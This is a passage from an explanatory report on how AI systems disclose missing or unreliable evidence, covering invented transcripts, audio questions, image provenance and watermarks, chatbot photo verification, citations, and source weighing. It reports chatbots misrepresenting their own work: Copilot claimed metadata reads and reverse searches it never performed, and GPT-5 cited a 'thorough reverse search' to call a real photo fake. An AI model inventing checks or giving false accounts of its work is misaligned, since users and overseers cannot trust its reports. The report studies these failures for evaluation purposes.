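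Mesolitica's version invented much less but also lost real speech, and it omitted all speech in 58% of clips with repeated words. Across the five versions Zolkepli compared, those that produced no text during noise tended to miss more real phrases. This is the audio equivalent of false abstention, and on a test that used only silent clips, the version that missed the most real speech would have scored best. Zolkepli's own retraining on recordings with and without the stock phrases reduced invented words for room noise to 2.4% and recovered more real speech than the original.

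Rates vary widely depending on the clips and what counts as output. Large-v3 produced output for all 1,810 clips if a stray full stop counts. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test by Barański and colleagues in which the same model produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. Whisper can also invent text when a recording contains speech. Adding noises before or after the speech had often caused this, so *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) did so with 80 short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly.

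Models invent far less text from ordinary recordings, but what they invent can do harm. In a study that Zolkepli cites, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder, and with comparison speakers. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these were harmful, for example because they described violence. The rate was higher for speakers with long pauses, a symptom of aphasia, so a doctor reading such a transcript may see an ordinary sentence where the patient was silent.

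Whisper large-v3 is no longer the most accurate system of its kind, but Zolkepli counts about 4.6 million downloads a month from one popular site, so its errors still matter. A transcript can also easily disclose a gap. The doctor would learn more from "[14 seconds without speech]" than from an empty line, although the software that detects speech may be better placed than Whisper to write it.

### Questions about recordings

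Audio-language models, which answer questions about sound, are freer to explain what they can't hear. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) tested ten of them, including Gemini 3.7 Flash. On questions about the context of a piece of music or a sound, every model gave unsupported answers more than half the time. The models often accepted what the question implied without checking it against the recording. Qwen2.5-Omni made few errors on factual questions about speech and other sounds, partly because it declined to answer about three-quarters of those questions.

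The form of the question can also push a model into answering. *AQUA-Bench* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions that didn't fit the recording or had only wrong options. The models often picked an option anyway, though explicit instructions and step-by-step reasoning restored much of their ability to decline. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) removes this pressure by offering no options, and mixes questions the recording answers with questions it doesn't. For one of its sets, people were told to write unanswerable questions that looked answerable from the passage, which is closer to a user asking about a detail the speaker never mentioned.

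A model's confidence is again a poor substitute for telling the user that the recording is missing. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (2026) tested models on the questions and answer options without the audio. The models' measured uncertainty rose only slightly, and on average it became harder to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

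In video, the picture also suggests what the sound should be. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) replaces a video's soundtrack with silence and asks the model to describe the audio. If the video shows a dog opening its mouth and the model reports barking, the test counts the barking as invented. The test also includes the original videos, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by calling every video silent.

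Models can also make the opposite mistake of saying a recording is missing when they have received it. In an example from *HalluAudio* (2026), models were asked what the woman in a recording said, and the correct answer was that no woman spoke. Two older models responded as if they had no recording: Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user to provide the audio, and Phi-4-Multimodal said there was no clip. Such a reply looks like careful disclosure, but it would lead the user to try to fix an upload that had worked.

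A good test should therefore check both whether the model declines to answer and what problem it reports. *Pardon?* (2026) masks the part of a recording needed to answer a question, such as the name of a city, with silence or noise. A model gets one point if it identifies the missing information or asks the speaker to repeat it, and half a point if it only says "I can't answer this question." The same scoring would work for a blurred photo of a pill bottle.

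## Can models tell users that an image or recording may be manipulated?

A fake photo can be sharp, so a model needs grounds other than image quality for suspecting one. Suppose a user sends a photo of a burning warehouse and asks whether it is real. The model might find a visible flaw, such as a railing that passes through a lamp post. The file might contain a record that an image generator made it. Or a web search might find the same picture in a news story from 2019.

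The strange railing is weak evidence of manipulation, because phones sometimes garble small details when they sharpen a photo. A record from an image generator is much stronger evidence, and it doesn't depend on how the picture looks. The old news story would reveal a different problem, a real photo with a false caption. Studying the railing couldn't reveal that, because nothing in the picture would be fake.

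### How a signed record works

The best-known standard for technical records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Google and OpenAI. C2PA calls such a record a Content Credential. If a photographer takes the warehouse photo with a camera that supports the standard, the camera records statements about the photo, such as the time, place and device. It also computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that would change if even one pixel did.

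The camera then signs the statements and the hash with a private key, a secret number. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature came from that private key, but not to forge a signature. The signature identifies the camera or program rather than the photographer, because the core standard doesn't cover personal identity. Photographers can use an extension to add their names to the record.

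Next, the photographer crops the photo in an editing program that also supports the standard. The program checks the camera's record against the uncropped photo. It has to do this now because later viewers won't have the uncropped photo. The program then writes a new record that contains the camera's record, the result of the check, a note about the crop and a hash of the cropped picture, and signs this new record with its own key. If the photographer combines several pictures, the new record can include the history of each.

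When a reader opens the photo in an app that supports the standard, the app recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It also checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. If someone has since pasted in a fire engine with other software, the hashes won't match.

A valid record doesn't show that the picture is truthful, as C2PA points out. A camera would sign a photo of a staged fire, and probably a photo of a screen showing a fake image.

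### How an invisible watermark differs

A watermark is part of the picture itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID has an encoder program that slightly changes the pixels of a finished image, in ways people can't normally see, and a decoder program that looks for the pattern. The version tested in *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) can hide 136 bits in an image, about as much as 17 letters of text. That is enough for an identification number but not for a history of edits, though the number can lead to a full record stored elsewhere.

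Watermarks survive most everyday changes. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 kinds of edits, including compression, noise and colour changes, to 10,000 images. With the decoder set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, it detected 99.98% of the watermarks, and 98.06% after combinations of edits at their most severe. Deliberate attacks are harder to withstand, and the researchers consider perfect security impossible. They also describe how the decoder can abstain when the result is unclear.

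OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to its images in May 2026, alongside C2PA records, and to supported audio in July. By then, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to IT Brief. But a model doesn't detect these marks just by processing the image. In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) asked Gemini to judge images made with Gemini. Its accuracy was about 10% lower when the images had the watermark. They suggest that the watermark hides some visible flaws. Another possible reason is that removing it for the comparison added new ones.

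Claude and OpenAI's models also can't check signed records themselves, because the records are part of a file's metadata, which these models don't read. The software around the model has to run the check and pass on the result in words. Google has built this check into the Gemini app, Search and Chrome.

### What a missing record shows

C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without a Content Credential. Many authentic photos never had one, and others have lost theirs. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and changes of file format as possible causes of the loss. For example, a social network may compress a photo and save it as a new file without the credential. Even if the network copied the credential across, its hash would no longer match the compressed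 pixels.

A missing provenance record is more informative when the file should have one. 9to5Google reports that Google's Pixel 10 phones add a C2PA record to every photo taken with the built-in camera app. If a user says a photo came straight from one of these phones but it has no record, the file has probably been changed since it was taken, possibly only by a messaging app that shrank it.

OpenAI has a public tool that checks images, audio files and PDFs for both kinds of mark, but only for marks from its own products. When the tool finds no mark, OpenAI draws no definite conclusion, because a voice message, for example, could still be a clone made with another company's software. A positive result needs careful wording, because it shows only that an OpenAI tool processed the file. A real photo that somebody brightened in ChatGPT might carry the same watermark as an image ChatGPT generated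 from scratch.

Laws may increase the number of marked files. In October 2026 OpenAI extended its marking to text in the European Union to comply with the EU AI Act. Marking helps a model only if the mark survives and the software around the model can read it.

### Tests on real photos

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten news photos and asked whether each was real and who took it, where and when. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that only 14 of 280 queries produced the correct place, date and photographer. GPT-5, the newest model, got all three right just over a quarter of the time. All ten photos were real, but every chatbot called at least one AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so for six.

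The chatbots often failed because of how they searched. A reverse image search compares a picture's colours, shapes and textures with those of pictures in a database. Most of the chatbots instead described the photo in words and searched for the description. One searched for "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" and placed an earthquake-damaged house in Morocco in wartime Ukraine, since the description fits damage in both places. Such a search can easily miss a widely published photo, so finding no match is poor evidence that a photo is fake. GPT-5 nevertheless called a Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza AI-generated because, it said, "a thorough reverse search" had not found it in reputable outlets.

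In February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about the claims it was investigating. It counted 39 major errors in five months. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a broken plane window as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact had published its correction. Full Fact didn't report an error rate, so its trial doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

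Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that few people use them through the developer channel. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. The links may explain some of the errors, but a model that can't open an image should tell the user so instead of judging it.

### Tests on fakes

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, made 20 videos of false news stories with OpenAI's video generator, Sora. Its analysts asked three chatbots about each video twice, once with "is this real" and once with "is this AI-generated". They did this with Sora's visible logo in place and again without it. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, report these results:

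| | Grok | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to identify the fake, no logo | 95% | 92.5% | 78% |
| Failed to identify the fake, with logo | 30% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Disclosed that it can't detect AI-generated content | 13% | 2.5% | 10% |

The failures include cases in which the chatbot declined to answer, so not all of them are confident errors. But ChatGPT mentioned its limits in only 2.5% of tests, so few of its failures can have been admissions that it couldn't tell. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated", but didn't explain why ChatGPT rarely tells users this.

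Gemini did much better on images from Google's own generator, identifying all five in a small extra test even without their visible marks. It probably used the SynthID decoder, which would explain why it did so badly on Sora's videos. But all the videos in the main test were fake, so a chatbot that called everything AI-generated would have scored perfectly.

Salamon and colleagues showed six models 350 generated faces and 50 real ones. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate, at 78.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Results depended heavily on which generator had made the face. The six models averaged 80.6% on faces from Flux.2 Pro but only 50.4% on faces from Gemini 3. A model's failure to find a visible flaw in a portrait is therefore weak evidence that the portrait is real.

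Forged documents are even harder to detect. *SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 notices, receipts, screenshots and similar images generated by GPT Image 2. On average, the models caught 31.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 17.1% of 450 real images. When they missed a fake, 66.1% of their explanations cited its structured layout as a sign that it was real. Image generators can copy a bank's layout, so a receipt that looks right is little evidence that a payment was made.

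The models caught 34.4% of fakes that looked like clean digital files but only 18.1% of those that looked like photos of a screen. Glare and odd angles provide an innocent explanation for a fake's flaws. The commercial models, however, caught more of the fakes that looked like faxes than of those that looked like clean files. Twenty students who judged some of the same images also struggled. By majority vote, they caught 63% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 27% of the real images.

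### Why most warnings could be wrong

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images, and 2% of the images it receives are fake. Out of 10,000 images, it would sort them like this:

| | Fake | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| No warning | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 warnings, or about 27%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags only a small share of real images, but there are 49 times as many real images as fake ones. If half the images were fake, about 95% of its warnings would be correct.

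Reducing false alarms makes warnings more reliable than catching the remaining fakes does. If the detector caught all 200 fakes, 29% of its warnings would be right. If it still caught 90% but wrongly flagged only 0.5% of real images, 79% of its warnings would be right. A watermark decoder with a false alarm rate of 0.1% can therefore support a much firmer statement than a model that judges by appearance.

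The same calculation works with the error rates that Yang and colleagues measured:

| | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged | Warnings that are right if 2% are fake | Warnings that are right if 50% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% | 9% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% | 26% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 0.4% | 39% | 97% |
| Hive AI, a specialised detector | 75.2% | 0.9% | 63% | 99% |

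Gemini's 39% is very uncertain because it depends on about two wrongly flagged images out of 450. All four systems may also do better or worse on fakes from other generators. Developers rarely know what share of the images they receive is fake. That share is probably higher among pictures that users ask about because something seemed wrong than among ordinary holiday photos and receipts.

A warning from a second, equally good detector would raise the probability of a fake from 27% to about 87%, but only if the two detectors' errors were independent. Two models that both treat smooth skin as a sign of fakery will tend to flag the same real portraits. An earlier copy of the picture without the disputed detail would be far better evidence.

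### Giving the ground instead of a verdict

A false accusation can hurt people who are telling the truth. If an AI system says a real photo of a bombed street is fake, readers may dismiss the photographer and the victims. Yang and colleagues warn that nobody should accuse a source of fabrication based on a detector's output alone. Failing to flag a fake also does harm, since a seller who trusts a forged image of a bank transfer may ship the goods and never get paid.

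The right response depends on what the user can do next. If there is a 27% chance that the transfer is forged, the seller should obviously check the bank account before shipping, which takes a minute. But 27% is far too low to justify calling the buyer a fraud. A warning that gives the reason for suspicion prompts the check without making the accusation. Here are some examples:

| What the system found | What it could tell the user |
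|---|---|
| A visible flaw | "The digits in the amount are thicker than the other text. Editing or compression could cause that, so check your account before you ship." |
| A watermark | "This file has an OpenAI watermark, so an OpenAI tool created or edited it." |
| A hash that doesn't match | "The file has changed since its record was signed. Resizing alone could explain this." |
| An earlier copy | "A news site published this photo in 2019, so it can't show today's fire." |
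| No mark or record | "I found no watermark or signed record. Many real photos don't have one." |

The system should give the last reply only to users who ask whether a picture is real. If it can't check for marks, it should say so instead, and add that it can't reliably recognise a fake by its appearance.

These statements help only if the checks took place. In the Tow Center's test, Microsoft's Copilot claimed to have read a photo's metadata, run reverse image searches on three services and consulted US copyright records. It concluded that the photo, which showed an earthquake in Myanmar, came from Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The uploaded screenshot didn't contain that metadata. A log written by the surrounding software instead of the model would have exposed the invented checks.

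## Do AI answers tell reliable sources from unreliable and secondhand ones?

AI systems that search the web usually link to the pages behind their answers, but a clinic's sales page and a clinical trial get the same kind of link. Users therefore depend on the system to choose good sources and give less weight to bad ones.

### What a citation leaves out

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) described GopherCite, an early model that Google DeepMind trained to support its answers with quotations. When asked how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics, an older model, Gopher, invented a third Games in 1936. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that gave the years, 1932 and 1980. When it couldn't find good support, it replied "I don't know". Paid participants judged its answers correct and adequately supported about 80% of the time on factual questions that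 people had typed into Google, and about 67% of the time on questions that asked for an explanation.

When someone asked GopherCite what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The quotation was genuine and matched the answer, but it came from an advertisement.

Citations also rarely show whether a page's author saw an event or repeated someone else's account, which British police grade separately. A citation doesn't prove that the model used the page either, because a model can answer from memory and then attach a page that happens to agree. A later section covers how to check whether a cited page supports a claim.

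Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, propose that models cite their own memory as well as documents. Suppose a user asks for the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. The model finds a document that places the signing in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, but doesn't name the capital. It answers "Amsterdam", citing the document for the country and its own memory, with a confidence of 0.8, for the capital. To set these confidence figures for training, the researchers had the model write several short texts from memory and counted how many contained the right answer. A user who sees both citations knows that no document supports the capital.

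### Where the links lead

In February 2025, the Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, although a Google search for each excerpt returned the original article in the first three results. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 replies. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages.

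Some of the links led to copies. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles, and ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* story. An exact copy supports a claim as well as the original, but it may lack later corrections. A reader may also count the copy and the original as two sources, as in the earlier factory closure example. The Tow Center gives examples of this problem but no overall rate. It also ran each query only once, and companies have since replaced the models behind these tools.

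Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, graded the cited pages themselves. They put 100 questions to 12 systems and scored the 3,996 pages that came back from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three concern the content: relevance to the question, factual accuracy and neutrality. The others are freshness, a named and accountable author, open ownership, the site's reputation and a clear layout. The overall score gives the content measures one and a half times the weight of the others. Here are seven of the systems:

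| System | Overall score (out of 100) | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Site's reputation | Pages also in Google's first five pages of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 30% |
| Gensee | 81.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 37% |
| Google search (top five results) | 79.9 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.2 | |
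| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.4 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 21% |
| Tavily | 78.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 55% |

The web pages GPT-5 used were more accurate than Google's top results and came from more accountable publishers, though they were no more relevant. Few of them appeared in Google's first five pages of results, so GPT-5 was doing more than summarising an ordinary search.

The other 11 systems scored within about five points of each other, and these gaps may mean little. A language model did the grading, and its average error on 45 pages that two students also graded ranged from 0.37 to 0.91 points, depending on the measure. One of the researchers also works at GenseeAI, whose search tool came third. None of the eight measures directly assesses whether a page is a firsthand account.

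An average over mixed questions can also hide subjects where sellers publish much of the material. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on questions such as whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's disease. The researchers ran 540 queries from five cities and got 5,025 links. Businesses selling treatments accounted for 23.4% of them, and governments and other public institutions for 3.7%. The share of links to sellers varied enormously between chatbots:

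| Chatbot | Links to businesses selling treatments |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

About one in six of the commercial links led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that doesn't involve stem cells. The researchers believe these clinics wrote pages about stem cells only to appear in search results. If so, the chatbots were presenting the results of search engine manipulation as medical sources.

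These figures show who owns the pages, not how many answers were wrong. A clinic's page may be a good source for what a treatment costs. Jeremy Snyder, who led the study, objects that the chatbots present information as "a sort of ground truth with a little link". A parent would learn much more from a short note such as "this clinic sells the treatment" than from the link. Fact-checkers already have to disclose such interests.

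### Do models give less weight to bad sources?

A system that finds good pages will often find bad ones too. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) checked whether models can ignore the bad ones. They generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various websites and labelled each with a web address. In one pair, an article in the style of *Encyclopaedia Britannica* gives an institute's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a fan fiction story remembers it as $9.5 billion.

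The prompts told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. The researchers then set three tasks. In the first, the model had only the unreliable document and should have answered "I don't know". In the second it had both documents and should have given the reliable one's figure. In the third it had to write a summary without using facts found only in the unreliable document. These are the error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one, where there was one, imitated *Britannica*:

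| Model | Story only | Story contradicts encyclopedia | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose the encyclopedia's figure over the story's, so it could clearly tell the two apart. But when it had only the story, it nearly always repeated the story's figure. This is worrying for web searches on obscure subjects, where the only page with an answer may be unreliable.

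Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes noted a source's weakness and used it anyway. In one case, it identified a document as fan fiction in its written reasoning and advised caution. Its first draft of a summary mentioned grants in general terms, but the final version named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story, with no sign to readers that it came from fiction.

The scoring gives no credit for disclosure. In the second task, an answer that gave both figures counted as wrong, even though "the encyclopedia says $11 billion, and a fictional story says $9.5 billion" would be a good reply. The documents were also artificial, and the models sometimes treated the subject as possibly invented. However, reasoning models again did better than others on 413 pairs of real news articles into which the researchers had inserted a made-up detail. All the models tested now have successors.

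Reliable and unreliable news sites are harder to tell apart than an encyclopedia and fan fiction. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 132 real news sites that varied in reliability and popularity. They first asked each model a question with a numerical answer, such as how many pupils Haiti had per teacher in 1984. Next they told the model that one of the sites had given an answer, which was either the true value or a half, a third, double or triple of it. Then they asked again and measured how far the model's answer had moved.

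A model that takes reliability into account should change its answer more when a claim comes from a more reliable site. In matched comparisons, this happened only 51% or 52% of the time, and chance would give 50%. The rank correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change was 0.03, where 1 would mean that models always changed their answers more for more reliable sites. The correlation with popularity was also tiny, but slightly higher at 0.07.

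Larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. GPT-5, the newest model tested, kept 92% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model like GPT-5 may therefore resist many false claims because its training already supplied the answer, which won't help when the user asks about something new.

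A model could fail this test because it rates the sites inaccurately or because its answers don't reflect its ratings. Ashkinaze and colleagues separated these causes by having models rate each site before answering again. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with published reliability scores, so they were partly accurate but contained many mistakes. The size of the change in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, so the models used those ratings only in part. Because of both failures, the size of the change had a correlation of just 0.09 with published reliability.

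In this experiment, reliable sites were wrong as often as unreliable ones, because the researchers paired sites with claims regardless of whether the claims were true. Following the more reliable sites would therefore not have made the answers more accurate, though a model could not have known that from a single question. The results were similar when the researchers told two of the models that a web search had confirmed that the site made the claim, which suggests that distrust of the user's report does not explain them.

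### Recognising the better source and following it

If poor knowledge of websites were the main problem, models should do well when the prompt states how reliable each source has been. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested this with 500 invented scenarios and 13 models.

In one scenario, a reference binder is in either the upper or the lower cabinet. A trusted record says where it was at 10:00, and two sources later disagree about where it was at noon. According to the prompt, one source's earlier reports were right 7 times out of 8 and the other's 4 out of 8. The model must choose which location the evidence better supports for 14:00. The researchers then swap only the two track records and ask again. In a separate request, they ask which source has the better record.

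The researchers also varied other features of the evidence, using 48 requests for each scenario. The table shows results for eight of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The first column of figures shows how often each model named the source with the better record. The other columns show how many percentage points each change in the evidence moved the model's choices.

| Model | Named the better source | Track records swapped | Clearer evidence | Separate original evidence | Order of the text |
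|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 2.5 | 8.7 | −43.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 75.8% | 0.4 | 11.4 | 22.7 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 9.2 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 8.7 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 12.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 7.1 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

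Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol recognised the better source almost equally well, but swapping the track records never changed Qwen3.8-27B's choice and always changed GPT-6 Sol's. Occasional failures to recognise the better source don't explain such gaps. For Qwen3.5-27B, the effect stayed at 0.7 points when the researchers counted only scenarios in which it had identified the better source both times.

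These scores also overstate how well some models recognized the sources' records. When both sources had been right 7 times out of 8, GPT-5.4 answered that their records were equal in only 4% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 32%, compared with 99% for GPT-6 Sol and 100% for Grok 4.3. So a model that can pick the better of two unequal sources may still describe two equal ones incorrectly.

#### When ignoring the swap is reasonable

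A model can reasonably keep its choice after the swap, because the 10:00 record is also evidence. Suppose the record puts the binder in the upper cabinet, and binders move so rarely that the record favours that cabinet by 9 to 1 (an invented figure). The better source has been right seven times for every time it was wrong, so if past accuracy is a fair guide, its report favours its claim by 7 to 1. The other source is right half the time, so the model can ignore its report.

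| | Better source says "upper" | Better source says "lower" |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of upper against lower | 9 × 7 = 63 to 1 | 9 ÷ 7 = 1.3 to 1 |
| Probability of upper | 98% | 56% |
| Best choice | Upper | Upper |

The best choice is the same in both cases, but the probability falls from 98% to 56%. An experiment that records only choices would show no effect, though the user has far more reason to check the cabinet in the second case. Both sources' evidence in this test also lacked part of the binder's identification number, which is another reason to stay with the 10:00 record. Zhang and colleagues set no single right answer for disputed cases like this one and measure only what changes the choice.

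When the researchers added a trusted record of the binder's location at 14:00, the question had a right answer, and 11 of the 13 models gave it at least 96% of the time. These models therefore differed mainly when they had to weigh conflicting evidence.

#### Evidence quality had little effect

In the clear version of the evidence, the prompt describes a photograph, log, document or recording that shows the item's full identification number. In the weak version, part of the number is missing, so the evidence might concern a different item. Removing part of the number moved choices by at most about 15 points for any model, and by less than 5 for GPT-6 Sol. A model can therefore follow track records perfectly and still change its choices little when the current evidence might be about the wrong item.

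The models read descriptions of photographs, not the images themselves. The effect might be even smaller with a real blurred photo, because a model would first have to detect the blur. A severe blur could instead matter more than a few missing digits. The experiment can't determine how real photos would change the effect, but it does show that models often don't act on a weakness even when it is stated in words.

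The order of the text often mattered more, although it is not evidence about the binder. Qwen3.5-27B favoured whatever came last in the prompt, and its choices moved by almost 44 points when the researchers reversed the order. InternVL3.5-14B favoured whatever came first. GPT-6 Sol was nearly unaffected by order and responded instead to the time of the reported event. It gave weight to a report about noon but almost none to one about 8:00, which was before the trusted record.

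### Repeated and secondhand reports

In the main test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded strongly to whether reports rested on separate evidence or repeated the same record, while GPT-6 Sol hardly responded. But in another test, which compared two speakers citing the same record with two speakers citing separate ones, GPT-6 Sol's choices moved by 42 points. Qwen3.5-27B's moved by 59 points, compared with 9 in the main test. How well a model distinguishes independent evidence from repeated evidence apparently depends on how the evidence is arranged, so a good result on one test doesn't guarantee that the model will recognize five rewrites of the same blog post as a single source.

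Some models also responded to repetition that added no evidence. Stating one report twice moved Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 17 points, and having a second speaker pass it on moved them by another 10. The same changes moved GPT-5.4's choices by only about 3 and 1 points.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) examined repetition more closely in 13 open models. They gave each model two tables with conflicting facts about a fictional person, place or product and attributed each table to an invented source. When each source had only one table, the models generally trusted government agencies most, newspapers next, and individuals and social media accounts least. This test was easier than the one with real news sites, which gave a near-zero result, because a name such as "Civil Registry" shows what kind of source it is, while the names of two newspapers give little indication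 of which is more accurate.

The researchers then repeated the social media table while the government table still appeared once. Every model now favoured the social media claim, even when both copies came from the same account. They measured the average shift in preference under three arrangements:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two tables, from two accounts | 33.9 points |
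| Two tables, from the same account | 30.0 points |
| One table that names two accounts | 6.2 points |

How often the text was repeated mattered far more than how many people it came from. This is a serious weakness in a system that reads search results, because websites often copy each other and anyone can post the same claim many times.

Deleting the duplicate table would solve the problem in this experiment. Duplicates are harder to identify in real search results, because a rewritten article may share no sentence with the original, and two similar articles may come from reporters who worked independently. Schuster and colleagues instead retrained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated. The retraining, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping most of the model's original preferences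 between sources.

### Instructions that change what models rely on

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better prompts would make models use track records. They tried five versions of the prompt on three Qwen models, with all 500 scenarios. The table shows how many points swapping the track records moved the models' choices:

| What the prompt added | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
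|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts again, in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The organised facts and a rule for weighing them | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule required models to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the current evidence, whether reports were independent, and when the events happened. It also prohibited them from counting repeats as confirmation or basing their answer on the order of the text. It didn't specify which answer to choose.

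Organising the facts made the two larger models more sensitive to evidence quality, but the rule increased their sensitivity far more. With the rule, the effect of evidence quality rose from about 3 points under the original prompt to 16 in Qwen3.5-27B, and from 2 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. These models could evidently use the information but needed to be told that it mattered. The smallest model still ignored track records, although the rule made it respond more to whether reports rested on separate evidence.

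Restating the facts reduced the effect of text order in Qwen3.5-27B from 42 points to 7. Adding irrelevant text instead reduced it to 16, so part of the improvement had nothing to do with the facts.

Other prompts have had mixed results. When Schuster and colleagues told models to assess credibility and disregard repetition, the effect of repetition shrank, but usually not enough to restore the models' original preferences. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models took more account of reliability if they rated the source first. Telling models to weigh new claims in proportion to reliability also helped with this, but made them abandon correct answers more often. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), having a model judge the trustworthiness of documents before rewriting its answers raised its score on a truthfulness test only from 85.03 to 85.19.

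A rule for weighing sources is easy to add to a search tool, but the tool also needs information about how reliable each source is. Zhang and colleagues could state that a source had been right 7 times out of 8 because they invented the source. Web pages don't come with such a record, so a developer would have to supply reliability ratings or let the model judge from weaker clues, such as who owns the site and whether the author names a firsthand source.

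A model that weighs sources better also won't necessarily tell the user that they conflict. Zhang and colleagues required single-letter answers with no explanation, so GPT-6 Sol could follow the better source every time without mentioning the other one. A search tool could have the model add a sentence, such as "Two reports disagree, and I followed the one whose author was there."

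## Can models state how strong the scientific evidence is?

When a model answers a medical question from memory, it can't describe a particular source, but its answer could still indicate how strong the research is. A patient might decide differently after reading "yes, and several large trials support this" than after reading "yes, but only one small trial has tested it." Systematic reviews include such ratings, mostly using the GRADE system, so researchers can compare a model's ratings with them.

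### Ratings from memory

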